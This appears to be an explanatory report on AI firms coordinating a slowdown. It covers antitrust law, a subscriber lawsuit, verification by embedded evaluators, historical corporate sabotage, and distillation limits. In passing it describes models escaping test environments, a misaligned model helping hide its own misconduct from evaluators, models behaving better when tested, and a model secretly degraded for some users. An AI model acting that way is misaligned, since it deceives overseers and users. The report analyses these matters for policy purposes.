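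*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) suggests that an agreement to slow down might not be lawful, even if its purpose is safety. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and so endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It said that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute, and that anyone who wanted one should ask Congress.

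An AI company that defended a pause by saying competition had become too dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers. It could point out that the society's rule covered every project, however safe, whereas a pause might apply only to models that had failed a test, and end when they passed. An AI catastrophe could also kill people who had never bought anything from the companies, and Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason. But the rule of reason considers benefits to competition, so a company could more easily defend a safety standard that made customers willing to buy AI than one that only protected bystanders.

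### The law in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and it mentions limits on "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. If the object of an agreement is to restrict competition, the Commission does not have to prove that it had any harmful effect, which is similar to the American per se rule.

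In 2021 the Commission fined the carmakers Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had treated an agreement on technical development alone as a cartel, without any price fixing or dividing up of customers.

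European law leaves more room for a defence. An agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It counted lower pollution as a benefit, along with buyers' savings on electricity.

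AI companies could use this case to defend an agreement not to sell models that fail a safety test, especially if they kept competing on price and quality. A general halt to frontier training would be harder to defend, because it would leave much less competition.

### The suit against four AI companies

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies violated section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

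The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety, and Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

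They object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies jointly asking the government for regulation or even an exemption.

An exchange of public statements can be enough to prove a conspiracy. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors a letter demanding restrictions on other cinemas. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received it. The Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy from how they went along with the plan, without proof that they had discussed it with each other.

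But the distributors had accepted specific terms and changed their conduct. Musk and Hassabis did not name a model they would delay or give a date. Altman's promise to adopt embedded evaluators was specific, but doing so does not by itself slow anything down. Lehane's statement may be more useful to the plaintiffs, because it could lead them to evidence of the companies' private discussions.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which may be difficult because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month. The plaintiffs could point to the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced, but each company chose its own measures. They are asking for triple damages, a jury trial and a court order against the alleged agreement. News reports had mentioned no ruling by early December.

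### Four ways to cooperate

The legal risk depends mainly on whether the companies have promised each other to hold anything back.

| What the companies do | Risk under section 1 | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | Low | Discussing prices, release dates or unreleased products |
| Adopt a common test | Low to moderate | Designing the test to exclude a competitor, or agreeing to withhold models that fail |
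| Each pause on its own published rule | Low | Making the pause depend on what rivals do |
| Expressly agree to pause together | High | Covering more products, or lasting longer than safety requires |

Companies can tell each other how a model escaped its test environment without revealing when they plan to release the next one. Lawyers can attend their meetings to keep the conversation on safety. Congress protected similar exchanges in 2015, when it gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, though not for fixing prices or dividing up markets.

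Other industries routinely use common tests, but companies have sometimes abused them. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters to vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that an antitrust suit against them could proceed. A test that only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could pass would raise the suspicion that it was meant to exclude competitors, even if the test were sound.

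If each company pauses under its own rule, section 1 should not apply, because there is no agreement. A company might announce that it will stop training any model that shows a certain capability, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic took more legal risk in June when it said it expected to slow down if others verifiably did too. Conditional statements like this help companies coordinate, as the example of the five companies waiting for each other showed, which is also why they would worry an antitrust lawyer. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, had used a public call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. The rival had not accepted, but the FTC can act against an invitation alone under a different statute.

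An express joint pause carries the most legal risk. Felstead applies this analysis to Alaga and Schuett's scheme for pausing after a failed test and similarly concludes that voluntary pauses raise little concern, while a formal agreement could be illegal per se. A scheme in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Using an intermediary also does not make an illegal agreement lawful. In 2015, for example, an appeals court held Apple liable for organising a conspiracy among book publishers to raise the price of e-books.

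### Clearance, exemption or a government order

The mildest remedy is for the government to explain what it will allow. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they could use the guidelines to explain when a court should weigh the effects of a pause instead of condemning it outright. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" about a specific plan, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

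Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One noted that guidance is easier to change than a statute if the technology changes. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say which expert gave which answer, so the answers may not represent expert opinion as a whole. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests.

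Official clearance does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so a favourable letter would not have prevented the four subscribers from suing. Informal encouragement from officials protects companies even less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme, but the Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. The president's blessing therefore may not cover everything that the companies that signed the White House accord agree on at their regular meetings.

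Only Congress can fully protect companies from antitrust liability. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

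Opponents of an exemption worry that it would let the leading companies discuss how fast to compete, and that outsiders might not be able to tell a safety measure from an agreement to compete less. One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Exemptions can also outlast their purpose. Congress gave insurers a broad one in 1945 and did not remove it for health insurance until 2021. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse".

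The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests are compatible, because a company might want a law that binds everyone and still fear that it will come too late. An exemption would let the companies act in the meantime.

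Congress could reduce the danger of abuse by exempting only specified safety measures, requiring the companies to publish the terms of their agreements, having officials attend their meetings and setting an early expiry date. Felstead also favours a narrow mechanism over a general exemption.

His cleanest solution is a law that orders companies to stop when their models reach specified capability levels. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its rivals, and the law would also bind companies that would never have joined an agreement. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation in advance to an antitrust exemption. But waiting for a law would bring back the delay that an agreement between companies was meant to avoid.

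### What a company would need to know about its rivals

Even a lawful slowdown may fail if each company suspects the others of cheating. To rule out cheating, somebody has to observe three things inside each company.

An evaluator can tell whether a company is building a more capable model by examining its training runs. The software that assigns work to chips records how many chips each job used and for how long, and the company saves copies of the model during training. The evaluator can compare these logs and copies with what the company says it is training.

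Comparing the company's records with its total computing use shows whether the records are complete. If a company has 100,000 chips and its records cover 92,000, it must explain what the other 8,000 are doing. Electricity use and bills from cloud providers offer a further check, because a company can alter its own records more easily than a supplier's.

Internal deployment is harder to see from outside, since a company can use a new model for research without telling customers that it exists. The company's access records show which employees and AI agents have used a model and when they started. These records would be enough to check that the company waited 60 days before using a new model in AI research, provided that the company and the evaluator agree on what counts as new. Otherwise, a company that updates a model slightly every week could claim that none of the versions is new.

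An evaluator who checks only a few records at random would probably miss violations. If a company runs 10,000 jobs in a month and 20 of them break the rules, inspecting 100 at random gives about an 18% chance of finding at least one, and inspecting 1,000 gives about an 88% chance. Because frontier training needs many chips, it is more efficient to examine all the largest jobs and sample the rest.

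### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators embedded in a company could attend meetings, question engineers and notice when staff no longer follow a written safety procedure. An evaluator who visits for a few days, as the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face did, may see little of how the company normally works. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step in making any commitment on pacing verifiable.

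The evaluators could also reduce the legal risk. If OpenAI's engineers inspected Anthropic's training runs, they would learn trade secrets and release plans, which competitors should not exchange. An independent evaluator could inspect everything and publish only whether Anthropic had followed its own rule. Rivals would get the assurance they needed without promising each other anything. But a report alone would not restrain a company determined to race, because nobody could penalise it.

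Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks alongside the employees. At the largest American banks, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work on site all year. They can demand documents, and their agency can order a bank to change its practices. An AI evaluator who depends on a company's invitation has neither power. If the company also pays the evaluator, or can end the arrangement after a bad report, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. This is why it matters that Amodei wants governments to make other frontier companies admit evaluators too.

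Bank supervisors have failed even with these powers. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on complicated trades, although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information about the trades out of its reports to them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. AI evaluators would need to be able to check a company's information themselves, and somebody would need the power to act on what they found.

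### What is in place

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has said it will adopt them. The two companies also share some data on how quickly their models are improving. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, but not for one with continuing access. The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so a rival would learn of a failed audit only if the company or someone inside it disclosed the result.

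These arrangements could catch careless violations and some deliberate ones. They are less suited to checking a promise to slow down, because the companies have not agreed on what rate of progress is too fast. An evaluator can confirm that Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model for research, but not that xAI is "pacing", because xAI has not said what it would do differently.

### What an evaluator could still miss

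An evaluator who knows everything about a company's own data centres may still miss work done elsewhere. A subsidiary, a partner or a foreign cloud provider could train a model for the company, so the evaluator also needs access to the company's contracts and payments.

Some progress also barely shows up in computing records. During a pause, researchers can think of a better training method, test it in small experiments and use it as soon as the pause ends. The evaluator would find that the company had kept its promise, and its rivals would later discover that it had pulled ahead.

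AI agents make checking harder because they can run far more experiments than a small team of evaluators can review. The evaluators will therefore need AI tools to sort through the records. If the company under inspection supplies those tools, a misaligned model might help conceal its own misconduct. A model may also behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it, which would mislead an honest company as well as its evaluator.

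Employees can fill some of these gaps, since a large secret training run would need many people to keep quiet. But they will speak up only if they have somewhere safe to report what they know and their confidentiality agreements allow them to tell an evaluator.

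## When companies attacked their competitors

A company that cannot reach an agreement with a rival, or cannot check that the rival is keeping it, might consider attacking the rival. States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes, but this has usually only delayed them. Companies have also attacked their competitors, sometimes with gunmen and more recently with hackers. A few of the victims went out of business, but most of the attackers eventually suffered serious consequences. None of the attackers acted mainly to protect the public.

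### Trading companies with armies

In the early 17th century the Dutch and English East India companies both wanted the spices of the Moluccas, islands in what is now Indonesia. Each had a legal monopoly at home and was ready to use force abroad. Their governments wanted peace, and in 1619 made the companies sign a treaty that gave the Dutch two-thirds of the spice trade and the English one-third. The companies' merchants then had to share trading posts, including one beside a Dutch fort at Amboyna, now called Ambon.

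In February 1623 the Dutch caught one of their own Japanese soldiers spying on the fort's defences. Under torture, he confessed to a plot to seize the fort and named the chief English merchant, Gabriel Towerson, as a conspirator. The Dutch arrested the English merchants and tortured most of them. In March they beheaded ten Englishmen and about ten other men, most of them Japanese. Historians still disagree about whether there was a plot. The Dutch governor already suspected the English of stirring up trouble with a local sultan, and men under torture were likely to tell him what he expected to hear.

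The two countries disagreed about who had the right to try the men. The Dutch thought the treaty let each company judge everyone at the posts it ran, while the English thought only a joint council could judge the other company's staff. A Dutch inquiry proposed to acquit the officials responsible. In 1654, after the Dutch had lost a war with England, the Dutch company finally paid £3,615 to the victims' heirs and others, and £85,000 to the English company.

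The English had decided to cut back in the region before the executions. They then withdrew from much of it and the Dutch came to dominate the spice trade, but the Dutch company gained less from the executions than it seemed to. English propagandists also used the affair against the Dutch in three wars.

The fur trade in North America became violent two centuries later, again far from any effective court. In 1811 the Hudson's Bay Company granted the Earl of Selkirk a huge area around the Red River, in what is now Manitoba, for a colony of Scottish settlers. Its competitor, the North West Company of Montreal, depended on the same area for pemmican, the mixture of dried meat and fat that fed its canoe crews. In January 1814 the colony's governor banned the export of pemmican, saying the settlers needed food. The North West Company saw this as an attempt to starve its crews.

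On 19 June 1816 a group of Métis (people of mixed Indigenous and European descent) allied with the North West Company met the colony's next governor, Robert Semple, at Seven Oaks. They killed Semple and about 20 of his men. The settlers fled, but Selkirk was already on his way west with discharged soldiers. In August he seized the North West Company's main depot, Fort William, and arrested several of the company's partners. The settlers soon returned.

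The colonial government sent a commissioner, who restored order and found fault with both sides. The companies then fought each other in court until they were short of money, and the British government pressed them to merge. They merged in 1821 under the Hudson's Bay name. The North West Company, which had won the battle five years earlier, ceased to exist, though its partners received a share of the merged company.

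The merger did end a destructive race in which the two companies had been killing beaver faster than the animals could breed. In parts of its territory where it had no competitor, the merged company set quotas, since any beaver it spared would still be there the next year. But in the Snake River country, where American trappers were arriving, the same managers tried to wipe the beaver out so that the Americans would have no reason to come.

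### The Royal Gorge

In Colorado in 1878 the courts were much closer, but they worked more slowly than the construction crews. The Denver and Rio Grande railway and the larger Santa Fe both wanted to reach the silver mines at Leadville through the Royal Gorge, a canyon only about 30 feet wide at its narrowest. On 19 April a Santa Fe crew started work at the entrance a few hours before the Rio Grande's men arrived. Over the next year, men rolled rocks down on rival crews and threw the crews' tools into the river. *Colorado Fuel and Iron*, a history of industry in the region, says that both companies hired gunmen and bought politicians.

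The Santa Fe won the first court ruling. It also threatened to build lines alongside the Rio Grande's, and the Rio Grande's frightened bondholders made the company lease its whole network to the Santa Fe. But in April 1879 the U.S. Supreme Court held that an 1872 act of Congress had given the Rio Grande the prior right to the canyon. On 10 June a local court ordered the Santa Fe to stop running trains on the leased lines, and the next day the Rio Grande's men took the lines back by force. Colorado Central Magazine describes gunfire, commandeered trains and besieged depots, though no reliable evidence shows that anyone died. At Pueblo the lawman Bat Masterson was holding an engine house for the Santa Fe. In one account he surrendered when the Rio Grande's men brought up a cannon, and in another the Rio Grande's treasurer paid the defenders to leave.

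Federal courts made the Rio Grande return what it had seized and put the company into receivership. It got the gorge under a settlement in March 1880, but had to pay the Santa Fe $1.4 million for the track there, or $1.8 million including a bonus. According to *Denver & Rio Grande Railway (Colorado) (1870-1880)*, the fight had been draining the company's finances, and its president sold a half interest to raise cash. The Rio Grande's right to the gorge came from Congress and the Supreme Court, and its gunmen had done little to help secure it.

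### An explosion in Buffalo

In 1879 Standard Oil's leaders bought three-quarters of the Vacuum Oil Works, which made lubricating oil in Rochester, New York, for $200,000. Its owners, Hiram Everest and his son Charles, stayed on as managers. In 1881 three of their employees left to open a competing refinery in Buffalo. The journalist Ida Tarbell reconstructed what happened next from trial testimony in a 1904 account, which The Observatory reprinted as *The Buffalo Case*.

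Charles Everest told the men that he would do everything he could to harm their company. He and his father concentrated on Albert Miller, who was supposed to run the new refinery. They warned him that he would lose his savings, and promised to look after him if he came back. A lawyer later testified that Hiram Everest had asked what the legal consequences would be if Miller arranged for the machinery to "bust up, or smash up". On 15 June 1881, during the refinery's first run, a still overheated while Miller was away and its safety valve blew off. The accident spoiled 175 barrels of oil, but hurt nobody and started no fire. Miller soon disappeared from Buffalo, and the Everests paid him $1,500 a year for very little work.

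The Everests did more damage through the courts. Vacuum sued the new Buffalo company four times over patents and a label. It lost most of the suits, and the one patent claim that succeeded earned it six cents. But the suits cost Charles Matthews, who ran the Buffalo company, thousands of dollars. Matthews testified that a Standard director, H. H. Rogers, had told him they would keep appealing until he got enough of it. The Everests also sued the Buffalo company's only experienced salesman, and dropped the case when he agreed to leave.

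Matthews sued them in return, and persuaded a grand jury to indict both Everests and three Standard directors for criminal conspiracy. The judge told the jury to acquit the directors because he could recall no evidence that they had known of any plan to damage the refinery. The jury found the Everests guilty in May 1887, as the Ann Arbor Register's *Two Millionaire Convicts* reported that week. (Tarbell dates the trial a year too early.) Six jurors later signed a statement saying they had meant to convict the Everests only of luring Miller away, though the prosecutor offered to prove that Standard's representatives had used money to get the statement. The judge could have sent the Everests to prison for a year, but he fined them $250 each.

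By then Matthews's company was in receivership. Standard's side paid $85,000 to settle the remaining suits, and all of it went to creditors and lawyers. Standard had refused Matthews's 1882 offer to sell the whole refinery for $100,000, so it got rid of the refinery for less than that, not counting its own legal costs. The attack was probably profitable, but it also damaged Standard's reputation, because many people wrongly believed that the company had burned down a refinery in Buffalo. Tarbell's work helped turn the public against Standard, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered its breakup.

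### Hackers and stolen information

Between October 2015 and February 2017, British hacker Daniel Kaye repeatedly disrupted the network of Lonestar, a phone and internet company in Liberia. He was working for Avishai Marziano, the chief executive of Lonestar's main competitor, Cellcom Liberia. According to The Bush Chicken's *Cyber Criminal Who Attacked Lonestar Cell MTN Systems Is Jailed in Britain*, Cellcom's side offered Kaye up to $10,000 a month to destroy Lonestar's service and reputation. People outside the rivalry suffered too. SecurityWeek's *UK Hacker Jailed for Attack on Liberian Telecoms Firm* reported that the attack knocked out telecommunications services in Liberia.

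A British court sentenced Kaye to 32 months in prison in 2019. Lonestar also brought a civil claim in London, the first in England and Wales over a cyberattack, and won against all five defendants (*Lonestar successful in first ever “cyber-attack” claim in the Commercial Court*, Brick Court Chambers, 2023). One defendant was Orange Liberia, formerly Cellcom Liberia. The Orange Group had bought the company in April 2016 and kept Marziano in charge until the following January. Nobody suggested that the Orange Group had ordered the attacks, but the court held its subsidiary responsible for what Marziano did.

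British investigators had estimated Lonestar's losses in the tens of millions of dollars, and Lonestar claimed about $50 million. It received $3.6 million for lost profits and $0.7 million for expenses, according to Ashurst's *The importance of valuing your case within 'the bounds of permissible optimism'*. Foxton (2023), the judge in *Lonestar Communications Corporation LLC v Daniel Kaye*, found that Lonestar's only witness had exaggerated how important the attacks seemed at the time. The court attributed most of the claimed loss to Lonestar's weakening position in the market, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Lonestar wins just under $4.5m for Orange cyber attacks* (2023), so Marziano's company was already beating Lonestar when he committed his crime.

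The attacks still cost far less than the harm they did. At $10,000 a month, Kaye would have earned at most about $160,000 over the 16 months, while Lonestar lost $4.3 million. The lawsuit then cost the two sides $23 million.

Ticketmaster, which dominated ticket sales for major concerts in the United States, wanted information about Songkick, a startup that helped artists sell tickets for up to 10% of the seats directly. One Ticketmaster executive said the goal was to "choke off" Songkick and win back one of its best-known clients. From early 2014 until December 2015, Ticketmaster employees repeatedly entered Songkick's private systems without permission, once in front of at least 14 people at a company meeting. The former Songkick employee who helped them received a promotion and a raise, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ticketmaster Pays $10 Million Criminal Fine for Intrusions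 into Competitor’s Computer Systems*.

Songkick sued, but it had stopped selling tickets by the time Ticketmaster agreed to pay $110 million to settle in 2018. The settlement also gave Ticketmaster Songkick's remaining assets, according to Radio X's *Ticketmaster agrees to pay $10m fine in Songkick hacking scandal* (2020). The criminal case ended in December 2020 with a $10 million fine that let Ticketmaster avoid prosecution, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Ticketmaster to pay $10 million fine over hacking charges* (2020). The executive who had run the division involved pleaded guilty.

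### Edison's campaign against alternating current

Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current is the closest of these cases to a company warning that its rival's technology is dangerous, though he never attacked a competitor's equipment. In the 1880s Edison's companies sold low-voltage direct current, which could serve only customers near the power station. George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which could travel much further because its voltage was easy to raise to a high level and lower again. The high voltage also made it more dangerous. In October 1889 a crowd in Manhattan watched a lineman, John Feeks, die among the overhead wires.

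Edison was probably sincere about the danger, since he predicted in a private letter in 1886 that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months. But he also stood to lose a lot of business. His laboratory helped Harold Brown, an engineer who killed dogs with alternating current in public demonstrations. Brown then arranged for New York to use Westinghouse generators in its first electric execution, in August 1890. Edison also wanted legal limits on voltage, which would have removed the main advantage of Westinghouse's system.

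Narrower measures, such as insulating the wires properly and putting them underground, could make electricity safer. After Feeks's death, New York's mayor had dangerous wires cut down. Edison argued in a magazine article that burying the wires would only move the deaths to manholes and buildings. An independent engineer could have tested this claim. Alternating current later became safe enough for ordinary homes.

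The campaign failed. In 1889 a newspaper published letters from Brown's office that showed his ties to Edison's company, which gave people good reason to doubt his demonstrations. Legislators did not ban high voltages. In 1892 Edison's company merged with a competitor that sold alternating current to form General Electric, and Edison lost control of the business.

Critics suspect Amodei of similarly mixed motives when he calls for a slowdown that would suit Anthropic. Edison's example suggests how to tell a useful warning from a self-serving one. Edison proposed a limit that would have hurt his competitor but barely affected his own business, and his company hid its part in the demonstrations. A company with a genuine warning can support rules that also restrict its own products, and it can let outsiders check the danger.

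### What the attackers paid, and when

All the companies wanted trade, territory or customers, so the first test of an attack is whether they gained more from it than they lost. Attackers can usually give another reason for what they did. The Dutch at Amboyna claimed to be defending a fort, and the governor at Red River claimed to be feeding settlers.

| Attack | What it cost the attacker | Years until it paid | What happened to the rival |
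|---|---|---|---|
| Amboyna, 1623 | About £89,000 | 31 | Withdrew from much of the region |
| Seven Oaks, 1816 | Its independence | 5 | Absorbed the attacker |
| Royal Gorge, 1878 (by the Rio Grande) | $1.8 million and half the company | 1 to 2 | Gave up the gorge for money |
| Buffalo, 1881 | About $85,500 and legal fees | 7 | Went into receivership |
| Lonestar, 2015 | $4.3 million and legal fees | 7 | Stayed in business |
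| Songkick, 2014 | $120 million | 4 to 7 | Closed |

The delays matter more for AI than the amounts. A court that takes seven years cannot protect a company whose rival wants to stop it this year, and Matthews's refinery was in receivership before anyone compensated it. An AI company that expected its competitor to build superintelligence within months would know that any penalty would come long after the result was clear. Fines therefore deter an attacker who expects an imminent catastrophe much less than they deter one attacking a concert-ticket startup.

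A company trying to prevent a catastrophe would judge an attack by how long it stopped the rival, and few of these attacks stopped one for long. The Red River settlers were soon back, and Lonestar kept operating. The Buffalo refinery stayed in business for more than six years after the explosion, then failed after years of litigation and the loss of its experienced staff. Songkick closed, but it was competing with a company many times its size, so nobody can say how much the stolen information contributed. An AI company that lost a few weeks of work to sabotage could also recover, by restoring its models from copies.

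### Distant courts, retaliation and talkative accomplices

Companies killed people where no court could restrain them in time. At Amboyna and on the Red River, the attackers acted as judges or soldiers in their own disputes, and governments stepped in only afterwards. In Colorado, judges could order both railways to hand back property, and the fighting was mostly bluster. The Everests and Ticketmaster operated where the law could be enforced against them, and they relied on secrecy.

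Two American AI companies would be in the same position as Ticketmaster and Songkick, subject to the same prosecutors and civil courts. An American company's attack on a Chinese developer would be more like Amboyna, because neither government would accept the other's courts and each would probably side with its own company. The Chinese government might also assume that Washington had ordered the attack. The East India companies' dispute over about 20 deaths at Amboyna strained relations between England and the Netherlands for half a century.

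Rivals that could fight back did so quickly. Selkirk seized Fort William within two months of Seven Oaks, and the Rio Grande took back its railway the day after the court order. Songkick and Matthews were too weak for that and had to sue. The leading AI companies are much more evenly matched, and their models are good at attacking software, so a company that sabotaged one of them should expect to be sabotaged in return. Both sides would then put effort into defence and revenge that they could have put into safety.

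The covert attacks became known largely through the people who carried them out. Miller fell out with the Everests and told Matthews everything. Criminal proceedings against Kaye exposed Marziano, and Ticketmaster's employees described their plans in emails. An attack on an AI company would need accomplices with rare skills or inside access, and such people often change employers. These cases fit well with Critch's warning that rivals would learn of a company's plan to disable their hardware.

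Several of the rivalries ended when one company absorbed the other or bought what was left of it. A merger can remove the pressure to race, as it did for beaver trapping in part of Canada. But the fur companies could have merged without the killings at Seven Oaks, which made both sides less willing to trust each other. AI companies that want to stop racing could merge or share their research without attacking anyone first, if antitrust law allowed it.

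### What the record leaves out

A perfect covert attack looks like an accident, so historians may never hear of the most successful ones. Suppose companies carried out 100 secret attacks and half of them worked. If 20% of the successes and 60% of the failures came to light, historians would know of 10 successes and 30 failures, and would conclude that such attacks work a quarter of the time instead of half.

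Famous cases are also more dramatic than typical ones. Most American railway rivalries ended in lawsuits, with no shots fired, so the Royal Gorge case may make competition look more violent than it usually was. Six attacks and one publicity campaign over four centuries are too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

The largest difference between these cases and an attack on an AI competitor is the stakes. The attackers wanted cloves, furs, silver or customers, and would have lost some money by doing nothing. Somebody who believes that a competitor is about to release an AI that will kill everyone could think an attack worthwhile despite prison, retaliation and a poor chance of success. The cases are still evidence about whether the attack would stay secret, how soon the competitor would recover, and whether an attacker can be trusted to judge the threat. The Dutch at Amboyna, for example,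 were certain enough to execute 20 men on evidence obtained mostly by torture. The cases cannot settle whether somebody who expects everyone to die would be right to attack.

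## How AI companies already limit rivals' use of their models

Leading AI companies already hold competitors back by restricting what they can do with the companies' best models. This is milder than sabotage, which nobody has shown one leading AI company committing against another. The restrictions matter more as AI takes over AI research, because a developer with access to the strongest model can build its own next model faster. Most of the restrictions are open, so competitors know about them, but in June 2026 Anthropic briefly used a hidden one.

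### Terms of service and withdrawn access

Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using Claude "to develop any products or services that compete with our Services", which includes training AI models. OpenAI has a similar rule. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay critical of Anthropic, calls this clause "absurdly broad" because it could cover any AI research. A company can enforce such terms by closing accounts or suing, but it first has to find out who is behind an account and what they are building. A developer that intends to break the rules can sign up under a false name.

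Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after learning that OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI had used Claude openly, and had also connected it to internal systems to compare it with OpenAI's own models. OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety tests, and later that month the two companies published safety tests of each other's models. Losing Claude did not visibly slow OpenAI, which released GPT-5 about a week after the cutoff.

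### Distillation

A developer that distils a rival's model sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The most valuable answers include the rival model's reasoning, because the new model can then learn how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor distils their models, because the competitor benefits from expensive research while paying only for a subscription.

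In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later charged $50 per million tokens (fragments of words) for the output of its best public model. Even at that price, 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost only $1.6 million.

A company can find and close accounts that send suspiciously similar requests, and it can hide its model's full reasoning from users. But a developer that loses access to Claude can turn to ChatGPT or Gemini. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had therefore begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Warning each other about fraudulent accounts carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down.

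Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, is sceptical of the companies' complaints. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argues that Anthropic has not published enough detail for outsiders to fully believe its claims. He also says he has little sympathy if Chinese companies are simply paying for ordinary answers. He suspects that companies could fully prevent distillation only by making their models less intelligent, and so less profitable.

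One way to tell a commercial measure from a safety measure is to ask whether the company would apply it to a competitor it considered safe.

| Measure | Commercial benefit | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Terms against competing models | Customers cannot use the product to build a rival one | Weak, because the terms cover careful and careless developers alike |
| Cutting off OpenAI | A direct competitor loses a useful tool | None given, and Anthropic kept access open for safety tests |
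| Blocking distillation | Rivals cannot cheaply copy expensive work | A copy may lack the original's safeguards |
| Limiting help with frontier AI development | Competitors progress more slowly | Developers with weaker safeguards progress more slowly |

The first two mainly protect revenue, and blocking distillation does both. Anthropic defended the last on safety grounds, but it would also have helped the company commercially.

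### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with filters to prevent dangerous uses. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 itself only to selected partners. If a filter detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. The launch announcement described these filters.

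Anthropic disclosed another limit only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks. It applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, for example by building systems for pretraining, coordinating training across many machines or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The system card listed three methods: changing the request, steering the model's internal activity, and slightly retraining the model.

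Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Some accounts misreported the estimate. For example, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) gave it as 0.03% of developers. The difference matters because a limit that is rare overall can be common for the people it targets. If the affected organisations used Claude no more than average, the limit would apply to about 30% of their traffic.

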